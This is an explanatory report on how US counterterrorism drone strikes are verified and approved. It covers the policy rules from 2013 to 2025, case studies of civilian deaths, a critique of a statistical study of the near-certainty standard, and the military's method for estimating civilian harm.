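# Target verification in counterterrorism drone strikes: checklists, sensors and human judgement

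## How a counterterrorism drone strike is prepared and decided

In a counterterrorism drone strike, a remotely piloted aircraft fires a missile or drops a guided bomb on people or a site that a government links to a terrorist group. The US military and the CIA have carried out such strikes for more than two decades, often in countries where the United States had few or no troops. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, estimated that by April 2015 these strikes had killed between 2,952 and 5,217 people in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen, including at least 488 civilians and perhaps as many as 1,124 (cited in Childress and Boghani, *Why the U.S. Doesn’t Always Know Who It’s Killing in Drone Strikes*, 2015). The ranges are wide partly because many of the dead were never identified.

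Target verification means establishing, before the drone releases its weapon, that the person or object aimed at is a lawful target. The evidence comes mostly from signals intelligence and full-motion video. Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications and from the location of the devices that send them. Full-motion video is the live picture from the drone's daylight and thermal cameras. Someone must then judge whether the evidence is good enough. In this report, "the approver" is the commander or official with authority to order or refuse a strike.

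### The sequence of a strike

One of the fullest public descriptions of the process is a 2013 Pentagon study leaked to The Intercept. It covers the 2011 and 2012 campaign in Yemen and Somalia run by the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which oversees the US military's most secretive units. The chain of approval has changed a good deal since then, but the order of the steps is still a useful guide.

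The process began with a nomination, for which intelligence staff in a JSOC task force worked with other agencies to build a case against a person and condensed it into a summary known as a "baseball card". The card was based on intercepts and long observation from the air, from which analysts compile a pattern of life, a record of a person's or place's routine. The task force sent the card to the regional military command, and it then went to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the secretary of defense, two committees of senior national security officials and finally the president. The president approved the target but, judging from the study, not each strike.

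His approval gave the task force 60 days to find the person again and attack. For the attack itself, it needed fresh consent from the regional command, the US ambassador and the CIA's station chief in the country concerned, and the host government was also supposed to agree. A slide in the study summarizes the rule as "One Disagrees = STOP". The task force also needed two forms of intelligence that placed the target at the spot, nothing that contradicted them, and a low estimate of harm to bystanders.

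On paper, several people could each halt a strike, but practice was looser. Somalia's minister of national security told The Intercept that his government heard of strikes "sometimes ahead of time, sometimes during the operation", and a former Yemeni official said that the Americans almost never coordinated with President Saleh. The time limit seemed to guard against stale intelligence, but a former senior special operations officer said it could also create pressure to shoot before it ran out, because analysts would then have to rebuild the case from the beginning.

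Successive administrations have since changed who approves strikes. In 2017 the first Trump administration let lower levels of command authorise them without White House approval, according to Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. The Biden administration restored the requirement for White House approval of strikes outside designated war zones, and in early 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed that requirement, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). Commanders at US Africa Command (AFRICOM), the headquarters for US operations in most of Africa, now have much wider authority to approve strikes.

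After the weapon lands, the aircraft usually stays overhead while the people watching its video make a first assessment, counting the dead and looking for survivors. A second assessment may follow if someone alleges civilian deaths. Doubt at this stage counts against finding that anyone was harmed, whereas before a launch it counts against firing if policy requires near certainty that no civilian will be harmed. AFRICOM confirmed that it struck the area of Jamaame, in southern Somalia, on 14 and 15 November 2025, but concluded that reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths there did not meet its standard, a preponderance of the evidence (roughly, more likely than not). UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, which relays reporting by Al Jazeera, adds that the command did not specify whether it had interviewed any witnesses. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee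 agency recorded 12 civilian deaths around the town, but these occurred over the three days after the strikes and amid ground fighting, so its figures don't establish who killed them.

### Who does what, and who sees what

Two people operate the aircraft, often from another continent. The pilot flies it and releases the weapon. The sensor operator, in the next seat, steers the cameras and keeps the laser on the point that a laser-guided missile will hit. US Air Force crews add a mission intelligence coordinator, who passes information between the cockpit and everyone outside it, much of it by typed chat. Video analysts at another site watch the same feed and keep a running log of what they think it shows, including the number of people, their sex and approximate age, and what they are carrying.

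All of these people can see the raw feed, but none has the authority to order the strike. The legal adviser, a military lawyer, tells the approver whether the proposed attack would be lawful and within the rules. The adviser relies partly on the screen and partly on what others report. What the approver sees depends on rank. A commander in an operations centre can watch the live video, though normally with the analysts' descriptions already attached. In the 2011–12 process, the cabinet officials and the president had the baseball card, a summary that other people had written from already interpreted evidence.

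So the people who see the evidence first-hand and the people who can refuse a strike tend to be at opposite ends of the approval chain. Letting a field commander approve strikes narrows that gap, which is a real argument for doing it, but it also removes review by people higher up who had no part in the hunt and no stake in its success.

A strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018 shows how the parts of this process work together and how they can fail. The account comes from the Pentagon's inquiry, which The Intercept (2023) obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and compared with interviews of relatives and officials. A special operations task force had spent months developing a target. That day its strike cell, the team that watches the video and runs the attack, followed a pickup and logged each "ADM", or adult male, who got in or out. Its members disagreed about whether the truck held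 four or five people. Their most experienced analyst later reviewed the recording several times and counted six, while Somali officials said seven. The cell had logged one passenger, 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed, as a man and had missed her 4-year-old daughter, Mariam.

After the first attack, the cell saw what the file calls a single "survivor running away from vehicle" and launched another missile, which killed the mother with the girl in her arms. The next day, AFRICOM announced that it had killed "five terrorists" and no civilians. An investigating officer from the same task force soon established that a woman and a child had died, but the command did not admit this publicly until 2019.

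He also found that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement. He wrote that time was "the biggest factor" in the misidentification. The cell had felt pressure to strike as quickly as possible, for reasons that do not appear in the unredacted pages. One member had six months' experience of analysing drone video, and some had none. Todd Huntley, a former legal adviser to task forces of this kind, told The Intercept that inexperienced staff and contractors feel strong pressure "to say 'yes'" to whatever they think the commander wants. If he is right, a commander who asks the cell for its view may hear only what they think he wants. Under President Obama, a strike like this had needed high-level approval, according to an analyst who served in a Somalia strike cell that year, but by 2018 a ground commander could authorise one.

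### Planned and sudden targets, named and unnamed people

US doctrine separates deliberate targeting, in which planners choose the target in advance, from dynamic targeting, in which the target appears when there is little time to plan. Deliberate targeting allows time to build a pattern of life, estimate the harm to people nearby and pick an hour when the street is empty. In dynamic targeting, the crew and the approver may have only minutes to answer the same questions, largely from what the sensors show at that moment. The two can overlap, as in the 2018 strike, which was prepared for months but still ended in a rush.

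The other distinction is whether officials know the identity of the person they are attacking. In a strike on a named person, they must establish that the person in view is the one they selected. In a signature strike, they act on observed behaviour that they associate with militants, without knowing who the people are. Childress and Boghani record that the United States began signature strikes in Pakistan in 2008 and that Obama extended them to Yemen in 2012.

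What counts as a signature has never been clear. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects examples that officials gave to reporters, mostly anonymously, between 2008 and 2013. Some are specific, such as unknown people seen assembling a car bomb in a compound. Others, such as travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound or "consorting with known militants", would fit many innocent men. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". He was an insider but also a critic, and his remark should not be taken as a written rule. Still, Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations in Africa in 2017, described a similar standard to The Intercept. He said that under the loosened rules in Somalia, any man of military age seen with suspected al-Shabaab members in the group's territory was a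 legitimate target.

A signature strike can follow long surveillance. In January 2015 the CIA attacked a compound in Pakistan that it believed belonged to al-Qaeda, without knowing exactly who was inside. The strike killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said the strike followed "near continuous surveillance", but as far as anyone has disclosed, the people watching never saw the hostages.

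### What the law requires

Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker has three basic duties. Distinction means attacking only fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Feasible precautions include doing what is practicable to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. The attacker is judged on the information reasonably available at the time, so a strike that kills civilians by mistake is not unlawful for that reason alone, and much depends on how well the attacker verified the target.

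Human rights lawyers have long disputed that this body of law applies, because they contest the US claim to be in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda in Yemen or Somalia. If there is no armed conflict, the much stricter peacetime rules apply, and a state may kill only to stop an imminent threat to life that it cannot stop in any other way.

### Where strikes take place in late 2026

Both official and independent sources keep running counts of US strikes in Somalia. AFRICOM reported 16 strikes there in 2022, 18 in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 124 in 2025, according to *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (Sampson, 2026) and other reports. The command's count for 2026 had reached at least 104 by 1 December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), an article for Antiwar.com, which campaigns against US military intervention. The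 pace has been rising. *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) dates the 91st strike to 5 November, so at least 13 more followed in the next three and a half weeks, about one every two days.

Independent totals are slightly higher. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 132 strikes in 2025: at least 77 against the Islamic State's Somali branch, 54 against al-Shabaab, the al-Qaeda affiliate that controls much of the rural south, and one against alleged arms traffickers. All these figures are for airstrikes and do not separate out drone strikes. AFRICOM's announcements, such as *U.S. Forces Conducts Strike Targeting al-Shabaab* (2026), give a date, a rough location and the name of the group, but AFRICOM withholds which units and aircraft were involved. In 2025 it also stopped publishing casualty estimates.

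The United Arab Emirates appears to have carried out a second, undeclared drone campaign in Somalia, in the north-eastern region of Puntland. Local security officials told The Guardian that Emirati drones had been striking there with American support for almost two years, according to the Anews report *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians* (2026). On 10 November a strike near Bosaso killed two men who, a relative said, were gathering frankincense. AFRICOM said that it "did not conduct a strike" that day, and the Emirates did not answer the newspaper's questions. Analysts who examined photographs of the debris thought that a tail fin came from a type of Chinese-made bomb that the Emirates have reportedly bought.

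Debris does not always help identify who carried out a strike even that far. In May 2026 a strike in the same region killed a pregnant woman and her three children. The fragments pointed to a Turkish-made missile of a kind that the Bayraktar TB2 drone carries. But Somalia, Turkey and the Emirates all use Bayraktar drones, as Axadle notes in *Investigation Identifies Turkish-Made Missiles in Deadly Somalia Airstrike*. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows who approved the strike or on what evidence.

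### Decision or ratification

American strikes, at least, always have an approver, and official accounts rely heavily on that fact. But a person can approve a strike without deciding very much. This report uses "ratification" to mean an approval that would have come whatever the approver's own examination showed. The commander in April 2018 relied on a team that had already logged a woman as a man. In Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State's leader, software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in helicopters to attack it, as Shabibi recounts in *Maven's dawn* (2026). Both commanders had the authority to refuse, but did either have enough time, and see enough of the evidence, to find a reason to?

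## The standards a strike must meet before it is approved

Approvers normally refuse a strike because the evidence falls short of some written condition. The most detailed American conditions on public record are in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), which lawyers and officials call the Presidential Policy Guidance. President Obama signed it on 22 May 2013 and announced it in a speech the next day, but his administration initially published only a three-page summary. It released the full eighteen pages, with passages blacked out, in August 2016, when a lawsuit seemed likely to compel their release. Siemion (2017) reprinted that text with an introduction in *Presidential Policy Guidance*.

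The guidance covered strikes and captures outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities", a phrase it did not define. Under Obama, these areas included Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and, for a time, parts of Libya, so the stricter conditions did not apply there. The conditions were policy rather than law, so a president could change or waive them.

### The five conditions of 2013

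The target had to be a particular person whom the United States could lawfully kill. Only the CIA or the Defense Department could nominate someone, and the nominating agency's general counsel first had to confirm that the person was a lawful target. The agency then compiled a profile from all the relevant reports circulating among the intelligence agencies, noting any gaps, inconclusive reports and contradictions. Officials blacked out the list of what else a profile must contain, so outsiders can't tell how many independent sources were required. The National Counterterrorism Center, which pools terrorism intelligence from across the government, added its own assessment. A strike required near certainty that the person under attack was "in fact the lawful target".

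The person's activities also had to pose "a continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". The nominating agency made this case in the profile. The Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of the national security departments, had to judge whether it could reach that conclusion "with confidence", taking account of credible information to the contrary. That sounds like a looser test than near certainty, and the published text contains no definition of "imminent".

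The near-certainty standard applied again to the target's presence at the moment of the strike. By then the committees were no longer making the decision, and the agency running the operation had to confirm that the standard was met. The drafters did not specify what evidence would be enough. They told the agencies to write "harmonized policies and procedures" for assessing near certainty, which the agencies have not published. The closest public equivalent is the requirement in the leaked Pentagon study for two forms of uncontradicted intelligence.

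The same agency had to be nearly certain that the strike would not injure or kill any non-combatant. That term excluded anyone who belonged to a belligerent force, was taking a direct part in hostilities or was "targetable in the exercise of national self-defense". Whether a strike met this standard therefore depended on how analysts had classified the people in view. An unknown passenger in the target's car, for example, did not count against the strike if analysts had already classified him as a fighter.

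Finally, capture had to be infeasible. The nominating agency determined this and submitted its reasoning, along with findings that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat and that no other reasonable alternative existed. It had to assess capture again at the time of the operation. If capture became feasible after approval, a footnote required the deputies to review the case quickly. But the rules set no level of certainty for any of these findings, and the agency making them had also proposed the strike.

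These conditions did not always require an agency to know the target's name. A separate section covered targets "other than identified" individuals, such as explosives stores and vehicle bombs, "manned or unmanned". An agency could attack a truck bomb without knowing who was driving it, as long as the target posed a continuing, imminent threat and the agency was nearly certain that no civilian would be hurt.

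### The path of a nomination

A completed profile went first to a working group of counterterrorism officials, which checked it for missing material. Meanwhile, the National Security Council's legal adviser received the general counsel's conclusions, and both lawyers had to consult the Justice Department. The file then went to the deputies of eight departments and agencies. They considered the threat, whether something short of killing would reduce it, whether a strike would compromise intelligence sources, and what a captured person might reveal. Their superiors, the principals, then took final positions.

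If the principals agreed unanimously, the head of the nominating agency could approve the target once the White House had confirmed that the president knew the agency head intended to do so. The agency head could not delegate this decision. The president made the decision if the principals disagreed and the agency head still wanted to proceed, or whenever the target was a "U.S. person".

A department that objected could therefore refer the choice to more senior officials but could not block it. Disputes over operations also went to the principals and then to the president. The leaked study's rule of "One Disagrees = STOP" was stricter, at least on paper, though it concerned consent to the attack.

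The guidance also allowed two exceptions to the ordinary conditions. When a fleeting opportunity arose against an already approved target, an agency could take a special plan to the president, with other departments consulted only "as time permits". In "extraordinary cases" the president could consider any lawful proposal outside the guidance, including one to kill a person who threatened only another country's citizens. The agency that carried out a strike had to report within 48 hours why it believed the strike had met the criteria.

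### How later presidents changed the rules

The Trump administration replaced the guidance in 2017 with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*. President Biden replaced those rules in October 2022 with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. Both documents are public only in redacted form.

| | 2013 guidance | 2017 rules | 2022 memorandum |
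|---|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the threat | The individual | The group | The individual, who must also belong to a group in an approved country plan |
| Confidence in the target | Near certainty of identity and presence | Wording on the target's presence blacked out | Near certainty of group membership |
| Harm to civilians | Near certainty of none | Near certainty of none | Near certainty of none |
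| Capture | Must be infeasible | Generally preferred; the agency decides whether it is practical | Must be infeasible |
| Who approves a named target | Agency head if the principals are unanimous, otherwise the president | The level of command set in an approved plan | The president |
| First report after a strike | Within 48 hours | Within 14 days of the end of an operation or campaign | Within 48 hours |

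The most important change in 2017 was to the threat test. Once the president had approved action against a group, officials no longer had to show that a particular member threatened anyone. An agency could propose "a persistent campaign" instead of a list of people, and under a footnote, it did not have to distinguish between identified high-value individuals and other targets. Its plan could also include departures from the standards. The ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* argues that these rules weakened safeguards that were already loose in 2013. The near-certainty standard for civilians still remained, with an instruction to use "all reasonably available information and means of verification".

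Biden's memorandum restored the test for individuals and required the president to approve each name. According to Kokotakis (2023), it applied everywhere except Iraq and Syria. A strike on someone whose name was not on the president's list needed a "variance", but the president could grant variances in advance when he approved a plan for a country. The memorandum also left agencies free to act in self-defence, including on behalf of foreign partners under attack. This can cover many strikes in a country where American troops accompany local forces.

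Trump rescinded the memorandum on 30 January 2025 and reinstated the 2017 rules, which have governed such operations since, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). In February 2025, at a meeting with AFRICOM's leaders in Germany, Hegseth signed the directive that loosened White House control of strikes. The directive also widened the range of people commanders may target, according to US officials cited in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Hegseth confirmed the new policy on social media, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*.

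A National Security Council spokesman defended the administration's change in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025): "We won’t tolerate Biden-era bureaucracy preventing our warfighters from doing their job." The requirement of near certainty about civilians formally remains in force. But the 2026 report does not disclose the plans under which commanders now work, or any departures from the standard that those plans allow.

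### Who was aboard the boats

Since September 2025 the US military has also attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. The White House report places these strikes under the president's constitutional powers as commander in chief rather than the 2001 law that authorises force against al-Qaeda and its associates. The report does not make clear whether the 2017 rules apply to these strikes.

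In the first attack, on 2 September 2025, a surveillance aircraft followed a boat with 11 people aboard off the coast of Trinidad. As analysts watched, they became more confident that the people were ferrying drugs, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth order on first Caribbean boat strike, officials say*. That judgement concerned what the people were doing, not who they were. A missile set the boat on fire and left two survivors in the water. About 45 minutes later, Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, ordered a second missile strike that killed them, The Intercept (2026) reported. The White House called the second strike lawful self-defence, while some legal scholars said that killing the survivors would have been illegal in any circumstances.

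Trump announced that the dead were "positively identified Tren de Aragua Narcoterrorists", referring to a Venezuelan gang. Bradley later told lawmakers that all 11 were on an internal list of people whom officials had judged to be lawful targets, according to an NBC report relayed in Common Dreams' *Hegseth Defends Boat Bombings as New Details Further Undermine Administration's Justifications*. If he was right, officials had names for everyone aboard. But members of Congress and their staff doubted the identifications from the start, and wondered why there were so many people on the boat.

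For the campaign as a whole, officials set a lower requirement. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee, attended a Pentagon briefing on 30 October 2025. She told The Intercept (2025) that the briefers said they "do not need to positively identify individuals on the vessels". The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties* quotes her telling reporters that officials needed only to "prove a connection" to one of the targeted gangs. Jacobs opposes the strikes, but Hegseth and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave lawmakers a similar account the following week. They said that the campaign relied on intelligence linking vessels to trafficking organisations, and that they did not necessarily know who was on board, according to a CNN report relayed by Latin Times. Seven government officials described similar admissions to The Intercept (2025).

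Officials who do not know who is on a boat cannot be nearly certain that no civilian is aboard, unless they treat being on the boat as enough to make someone a target.

By late October 2026, more than 70 US strikes on alleged drug boats had killed at least 240 people, according to The Korea Times' *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat* (2026). Another strike killed six people on 30 November, according to Ceder's *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026). The Pentagon's inspector general said in May 2026 that his office would examine whether the military had followed its six-phase targeting cycle. The evaluation does not cover whether the strikes were legal, according to CBS News' *U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors*.

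### What "near certainty" leaves to the approver

No published version of the rules expresses "near certainty" as a numerical probability. The 2022 memorandum lists the term in an annex of definitions, but officials appear to have blacked out the definition. A commentary in Just Security, an online forum on national security law, called the term's practical meaning an open question because a recent strike in Somalia under the same standard had reportedly caused an unexpected casualty.

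Two commanders can interpret "near certainty" differently and both approve strikes in good faith under the same rule. One might take it to mean that no more than one strike in 100 will harm a civilian, while the other accepts five in 100. Over 200 strikes, the first accepts up to two that harm civilians and the second up to ten. Separate doubts about a single strike also add up. If an approver is 95 per cent sure that the target is present and 95 per cent sure that no civilians are, and the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is about 90 per cent (0.95 × 0.95).

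These figures are only illustrations. The published rules do not require approvers to estimate a probability, so they must decide for themselves whether the analysts' description is strong enough. Adding a numerical threshold would not solve this, because approvers would still have to guess whether the evidence met it. An agency could test these judgements by comparing its past claims of near certainty with the results of the strikes. Post-strike reports could provide the data, but the agency that carried out the strike writes them.

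"Near certainty" still puts the burden of proof on those who want to fire, and a commander who admits to serious doubt cannot honestly claim to have met the standard. "Reasonable certainty" is a lower standard. In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) say that it applied to drone strikes under President George W. Bush and allowed for some civilian deaths. They then try to measure the effect of the stricter standard in Pakistan.

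### Did the stricter standard save lives in Pakistan?

Their data come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which gives a minimum and a maximum estimate of the deaths in each strike. The researchers took the midpoint and added up the civilian deaths for each month. They then used a regression discontinuity in time, a method that fits one trend to the months before a chosen date and another to the months after it. In its simplest form the model is:

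*deaths = α + β × cutoff + f(date) + ε*

Here *cutoff* is 0 before the chosen date and 1 after it, *f(date)* is the trend over time, α is a constant, and ε stands for everything the model leaves out. β, the jump or drop at the cutoff, measures the policy's effect only if nothing else that affects civilian deaths changed abruptly at the same time.

With the cutoff at July 2011, Raman and colleagues estimated that civilian deaths fell by about 12 a month. The average was 11.9 a month before that date and 1.7 afterwards. They also estimated that militants' share of the dead rose by about 20 percentage points. As a check, they looked for similar breaks in the number of strikes, the number of militants killed and the weather, and found none.

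The estimate is uncertain. With 22 months of data on either side of the cutoff, the most cautious of their three statistical tests gives a p-value of 0.069. That is the probability of seeing a drop at least this large if there were no real break, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Widening the window to 48 months reduced the estimated fall to 8.5 deaths and raised the p-value to 0.144. Analysing individual strikes instead of monthly totals showed no significant break.

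July 2011 is also 22 months before Obama announced the policy, so the signed guidance of May 2013 cannot have caused the fall in casualties. Raman and colleagues argue that officials were already applying the standard internally, and they support the date with interviews and a statistical analysis. One of the two interviewees they name, Luke Hartig, had been a principal author and manager of the standard at the National Security Council. He was well placed to know when it took effect, but he also had an interest in its success. The statistical analysis placed the change in the casualty trend between May and August 2011.

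This second step makes the argument partly circular, because the search finds the date when deaths fell most sharply, and a model with its cutoff at that date will tend to show a drop whatever the cause. By the paper's counts, there were about 12 civilian deaths a month before July 2011, fewer than four a month from then until the announcement, and about one every four months after it. That pattern would fit either a policy introduced in stages or a gradual improvement with several causes.

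The researchers discuss some other possible explanations: militants may have changed their habits, drones had improved, and the CIA had already killed many of the most dangerous people on its list. They reply that neither the number of strikes nor the number of militants killed changed abruptly at the same time. That counts against the idea that the CIA ran out of targets, but it does not rule out better cameras or militants avoiding crowded houses as explanations. A comparison country would have helped. The researchers considered Afghanistan but lacked the data. Their estimate that the standard averted 320 civilian deaths assumes that later strikes would otherwise have killed civilians at the earlier rate.

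According to the leaked Pentagon study, the military's 2011–12 campaign in Yemen and Somalia required near certainty that the target was present, but only a "low" estimate of civilian harm. The CIA may have followed a stricter rule in Pakistan, but in that case near certainty was not a single policy with a single starting date. Raman and colleagues have good evidence that strikes in Pakistan became much less deadly for civilians, but only suggestive evidence that the wording of the standard was the reason.

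### Layers of review, and elastic terms

Defenders of the approval system point to how many people take part. Mark McCurley, a former drone pilot who worked on operations in Yemen, told The Intercept that killing an important target involved "a lot of lawyers and a lot of review at different levels". The leaked study gives this view some support. At the end of June 2012 the military had 16 authorised targets in Yemen and only four in Somalia, and according to the study, relatively few senior terrorists met the criteria.

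But far more people were killed, and careful review of 16 names does little to protect people whose names were never reviewed. In 2011 and 2012 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded at least 54 drone strikes and other attacks in Yemen, which killed at least 293 people, including 55 civilians. The CIA, which reportedly kept its own list, probably carried out some of these attacks, and others may have been signature strikes.

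Critics also argue that officials stretched the key terms. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union objected to the military's 60-day authorisation to strike. If a threat is imminent, she argued, approval should not last for months, because that creates "a presumption that someone is always targetable". Her objection applies even more strongly to the later rules. The 2013 guidance provided for an annual review of approved targets, and under the 2022 memorandum the president's approval normally lasted until the next annual review. A longer period eases the pressure to fire before an authorisation expires, but it makes "imminent" even harder to take literally.

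The preference for capture looks similarly weak in practice. Captures made up only a quarter of operations in the Horn of Africa in 2011 and 2012, and foreign forces apparently carried out all of them. The slide showing the steps to a strike has no step for considering capture, although officials may have considered it earlier. The study recommended more captures, because prisoners and their papers yield intelligence. Jennifer Daskal, a law professor who had worked at the Justice Department under Obama, asked how much effort officials must make before they can call a capture infeasible.

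The Pentagon and the National Security Council declined to answer detailed questions about the study. A council spokesperson would not explain why the test for a target, "a threat to U.S. interest or personnel", was broader than the one Obama had announced, but said that his guidelines "remain in effect today". The study cannot show that anyone broke those guidelines, because the campaign it covers took place before he signed them.

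The CIA strike that killed two hostages in Pakistan in January 2015 came after the guidelines were issued and is harder to explain as a failure to follow the process. The White House said officials had been nearly certain that no hostages were there. If so, requiring more approvals would not have saved the two men, because nobody in the approval chain had any sign of their presence.

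## The checks made in the minutes before a weapon is released

Before some strikes, though not the one that killed the two hostages in Pakistan, people saw and reported signs of civilians. The outcome then depended on how those reports were handled in the last hours and minutes.

The US military's public doctrine sets out a series of checks for this period that are not specific to drones. The military generally treats weapons fired by drones like those fired by other aircraft, a Pentagon lawyer explained in a letter filed in court with the *Manes Declaration Exhibits* (Manes, 2010). Most of the detail comes from an instruction to the armed forces, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The instruction does not bind the CIA, whose own procedures are secret.

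Joint Publication 3-60, the military's manual on targeting, divides an attack on a sudden target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "fix" a target is to establish what and where it is. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon, look for restrictions, estimate the harm to civilians and ask the approver for a decision. Six checks matter most between the fix and the explosion.

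| Check | Question | Who answers | Is a fresh look necessary? | What a "no" does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive identification | Is this a lawful target? | Crew, analysts and approver | Yes | Stops the strike or sends the question to a higher commander |
| No-strike list | Is the target free of protected status? | Targeting staff, from a database | No | Stops the strike until a senior commander changes the entry, with two exceptions |
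| Estimate of civilian harm | Is the expected harm within the limit? | A trained analyst | Only in part | Changes the weapon or sends the decision higher |
| Legal advice | Would the attack be lawful and within the rules? | A military lawyer | Only in part | Warns the approver, who still decides |
| Clearance to fire | May this crew attack now? | The approver, usually through a controller | Not necessarily | Stops the strike |
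| Abort | Is it still right to go ahead? | Anyone watching can object; the crew or controller acts | Yes | Stops the strike if the call comes in time |

### What each check requires

Positive identification, or PID, is the required level of certainty that the person or object aimed at is a lawful target. It does not require knowing a person's name. The rules of engagement card that US commanders issued for the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined it as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". Soldiers who lacked that certainty had to ask the next higher commander for a decision, so their uncertainty did not always rule out an attack. Some counterterrorism strikes require near certainty instead.

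The 2015 instruction leaves each regional command to write its own procedures for PID, and it makes almost everyone responsible for achieving it, from commanders and air controllers to weapons operators and intelligence analysts. It sets no minimum number of sources or minutes of observation. A footnote refers to a characterisation of what the sensors have detected that is "sufficient to support an engagement decision", which is close to circular because it doesn't specify what makes the evidence sufficient. Marchant (2019), in *Know Your Enemy*, compared American, British and German practice and found that groups differed in how they understood the standards for verifying a target.

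Each regional command keeps a no-strike list of places that its forces must not attack, drawn from a central intelligence database. The most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. A second category includes homes, markets, power lines and food stores. Before an attack, staff must compare the target with the latest version of the list. For this check, a match in the database is enough evidence.

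A place can lose its protection if fighters use it for military purposes. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative can then change its status. The two exceptions, which can overlap, are when intelligence confirms the military use and the strike cannot wait, and when troops are taking fire from the building. The list consists almost entirely of fixed places, so a search won't flag a car, whether it carries a family or gunmen.

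The legal adviser works largely from other people's reports, so if analysts describe seven armed men, the adviser considers an attack on seven armed men. The adviser can warn that the evidence is too thin or that the strike needs higher approval, but has no command authority. The approver then gives or withholds clearance, which a controller usually relays to the aircraft by radio. An approver who is watching the video may look again first, but clearance does not require it.

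Abort authority is the power to stop an attack after it has been cleared. The law requires an attack to be stopped if the target turns out to be wrong. A pilot can decline to fire, and a controller can call off the attack. If a laser-guided missile is already in flight, the crew may be able to steer it onto empty ground in the seconds before it lands. A video analyst on another continent sees the same video but has no direct authority over the person who controls the weapon, and so can stop a strike only by persuading someone else to abort it.

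Only identification and the decision whether to abort always require someone to look again. The other four answers can come from a database, an earlier calculation or another person's description. Using earlier work is often sensible, because an analyst with a month to study a building will usually describe it better than a crew with five minutes. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a Pentagon manual that places much of the verification before these final minutes. But the earlier work won't cover people who arrived after it was done.

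### Estimating the harm to civilians

The Joint Chiefs' method for estimating civilian harm starts with the "collateral effects radius", the distance within which a weapon poses more than a set level of risk. Published tables give this radius for each weapon, including an allowance for aiming error. An analyst checks the area within that radius of the target for homes, clinics and other protected places.

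If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" for now and the analyst moves to the next of five levels. Each level allows a finer calculation but puts more restrictions on the weapon.

At the first three levels, an unprotected person standing in the open must face less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At the fourth, the bomb must explode inside the target building or underground, so that walls or soil absorb the fragments. The test is instead less than 1 per cent structural damage to neighbouring buildings, because the method assumes that civilians will be indoors and that the danger to them will come from collapsing structures.

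The analyst estimates a number of casualties only at the fifth level. Tables produced with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, give typical population densities for different kinds of building and for day and night. In simplified form, the calculation is:

*expected casualties = affected floor area × people per unit of area × share of them likely to be hurt*

Suppose a blast will affect a house of 200 square metres, the table gives six people per 100 square metres at night, and a quarter of those inside would be hurt. With these invented figures, the estimate is three casualties (2 × 6 × 0.25). Nobody has counted the people in that house. If observers have watched it long enough to establish how many people sleep there, the analyst can use their figure instead of the table's.

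Under the 2015 instruction, the casualty estimate was compared with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" set in the rules for each operation. If the estimate was higher, the strike could still go ahead, but the target was classed as "sensitive" and the decision went to a higher authority, in some cases the defense secretary or the president. The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told Defense Daily that the number had at least forced commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths they would accept. The Pentagon says that its estimates are rigorous and that it regularly updates the method with the results of past strikes.

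Those results may be a poor guide to how many people a strike hurts. Khan (2021) examined the military's own assessments of civilian casualties in the air war against the Islamic State in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*. She also visited dozens of bombed sites. In some places where the records listed one death, neighbours and survivors told her that a whole family had died. Analysts who learn only about the bodies visible from the air will learn too little about the people inside buildings.

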